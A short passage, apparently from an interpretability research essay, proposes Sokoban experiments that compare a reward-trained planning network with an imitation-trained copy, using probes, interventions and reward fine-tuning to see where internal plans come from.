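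Sokoban would suit such a study. Researchers could record the reward-trained network's games, train a new network of the same design to predict its moves, and repeat the probes and interventions on the copy. They would need to compare the two at similar levels of success, since a weaker player may have vaguer plans. The copy might well contain the same routes, because working out a planner's route is a good way to predict its next move. If altering those routes redirected the copy too, finding an internal plan that guides a network's behaviour would not be evidence that the network was trained on outcomes.

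A more revealing version would use a demonstrator that often takes needless detours. Like Maia-2, the copy might represent the information needed to find the short route but still make the detour. Researchers could then reward it for solving levels quickly and see what changes inside it. If retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, the reward would probably have changed how the network uses representations it had learned by imitation. If the improvement depended on new states in earlier layers, researchers could alter those states and test whether the network pushed boxes towards different targets or only took different routes.
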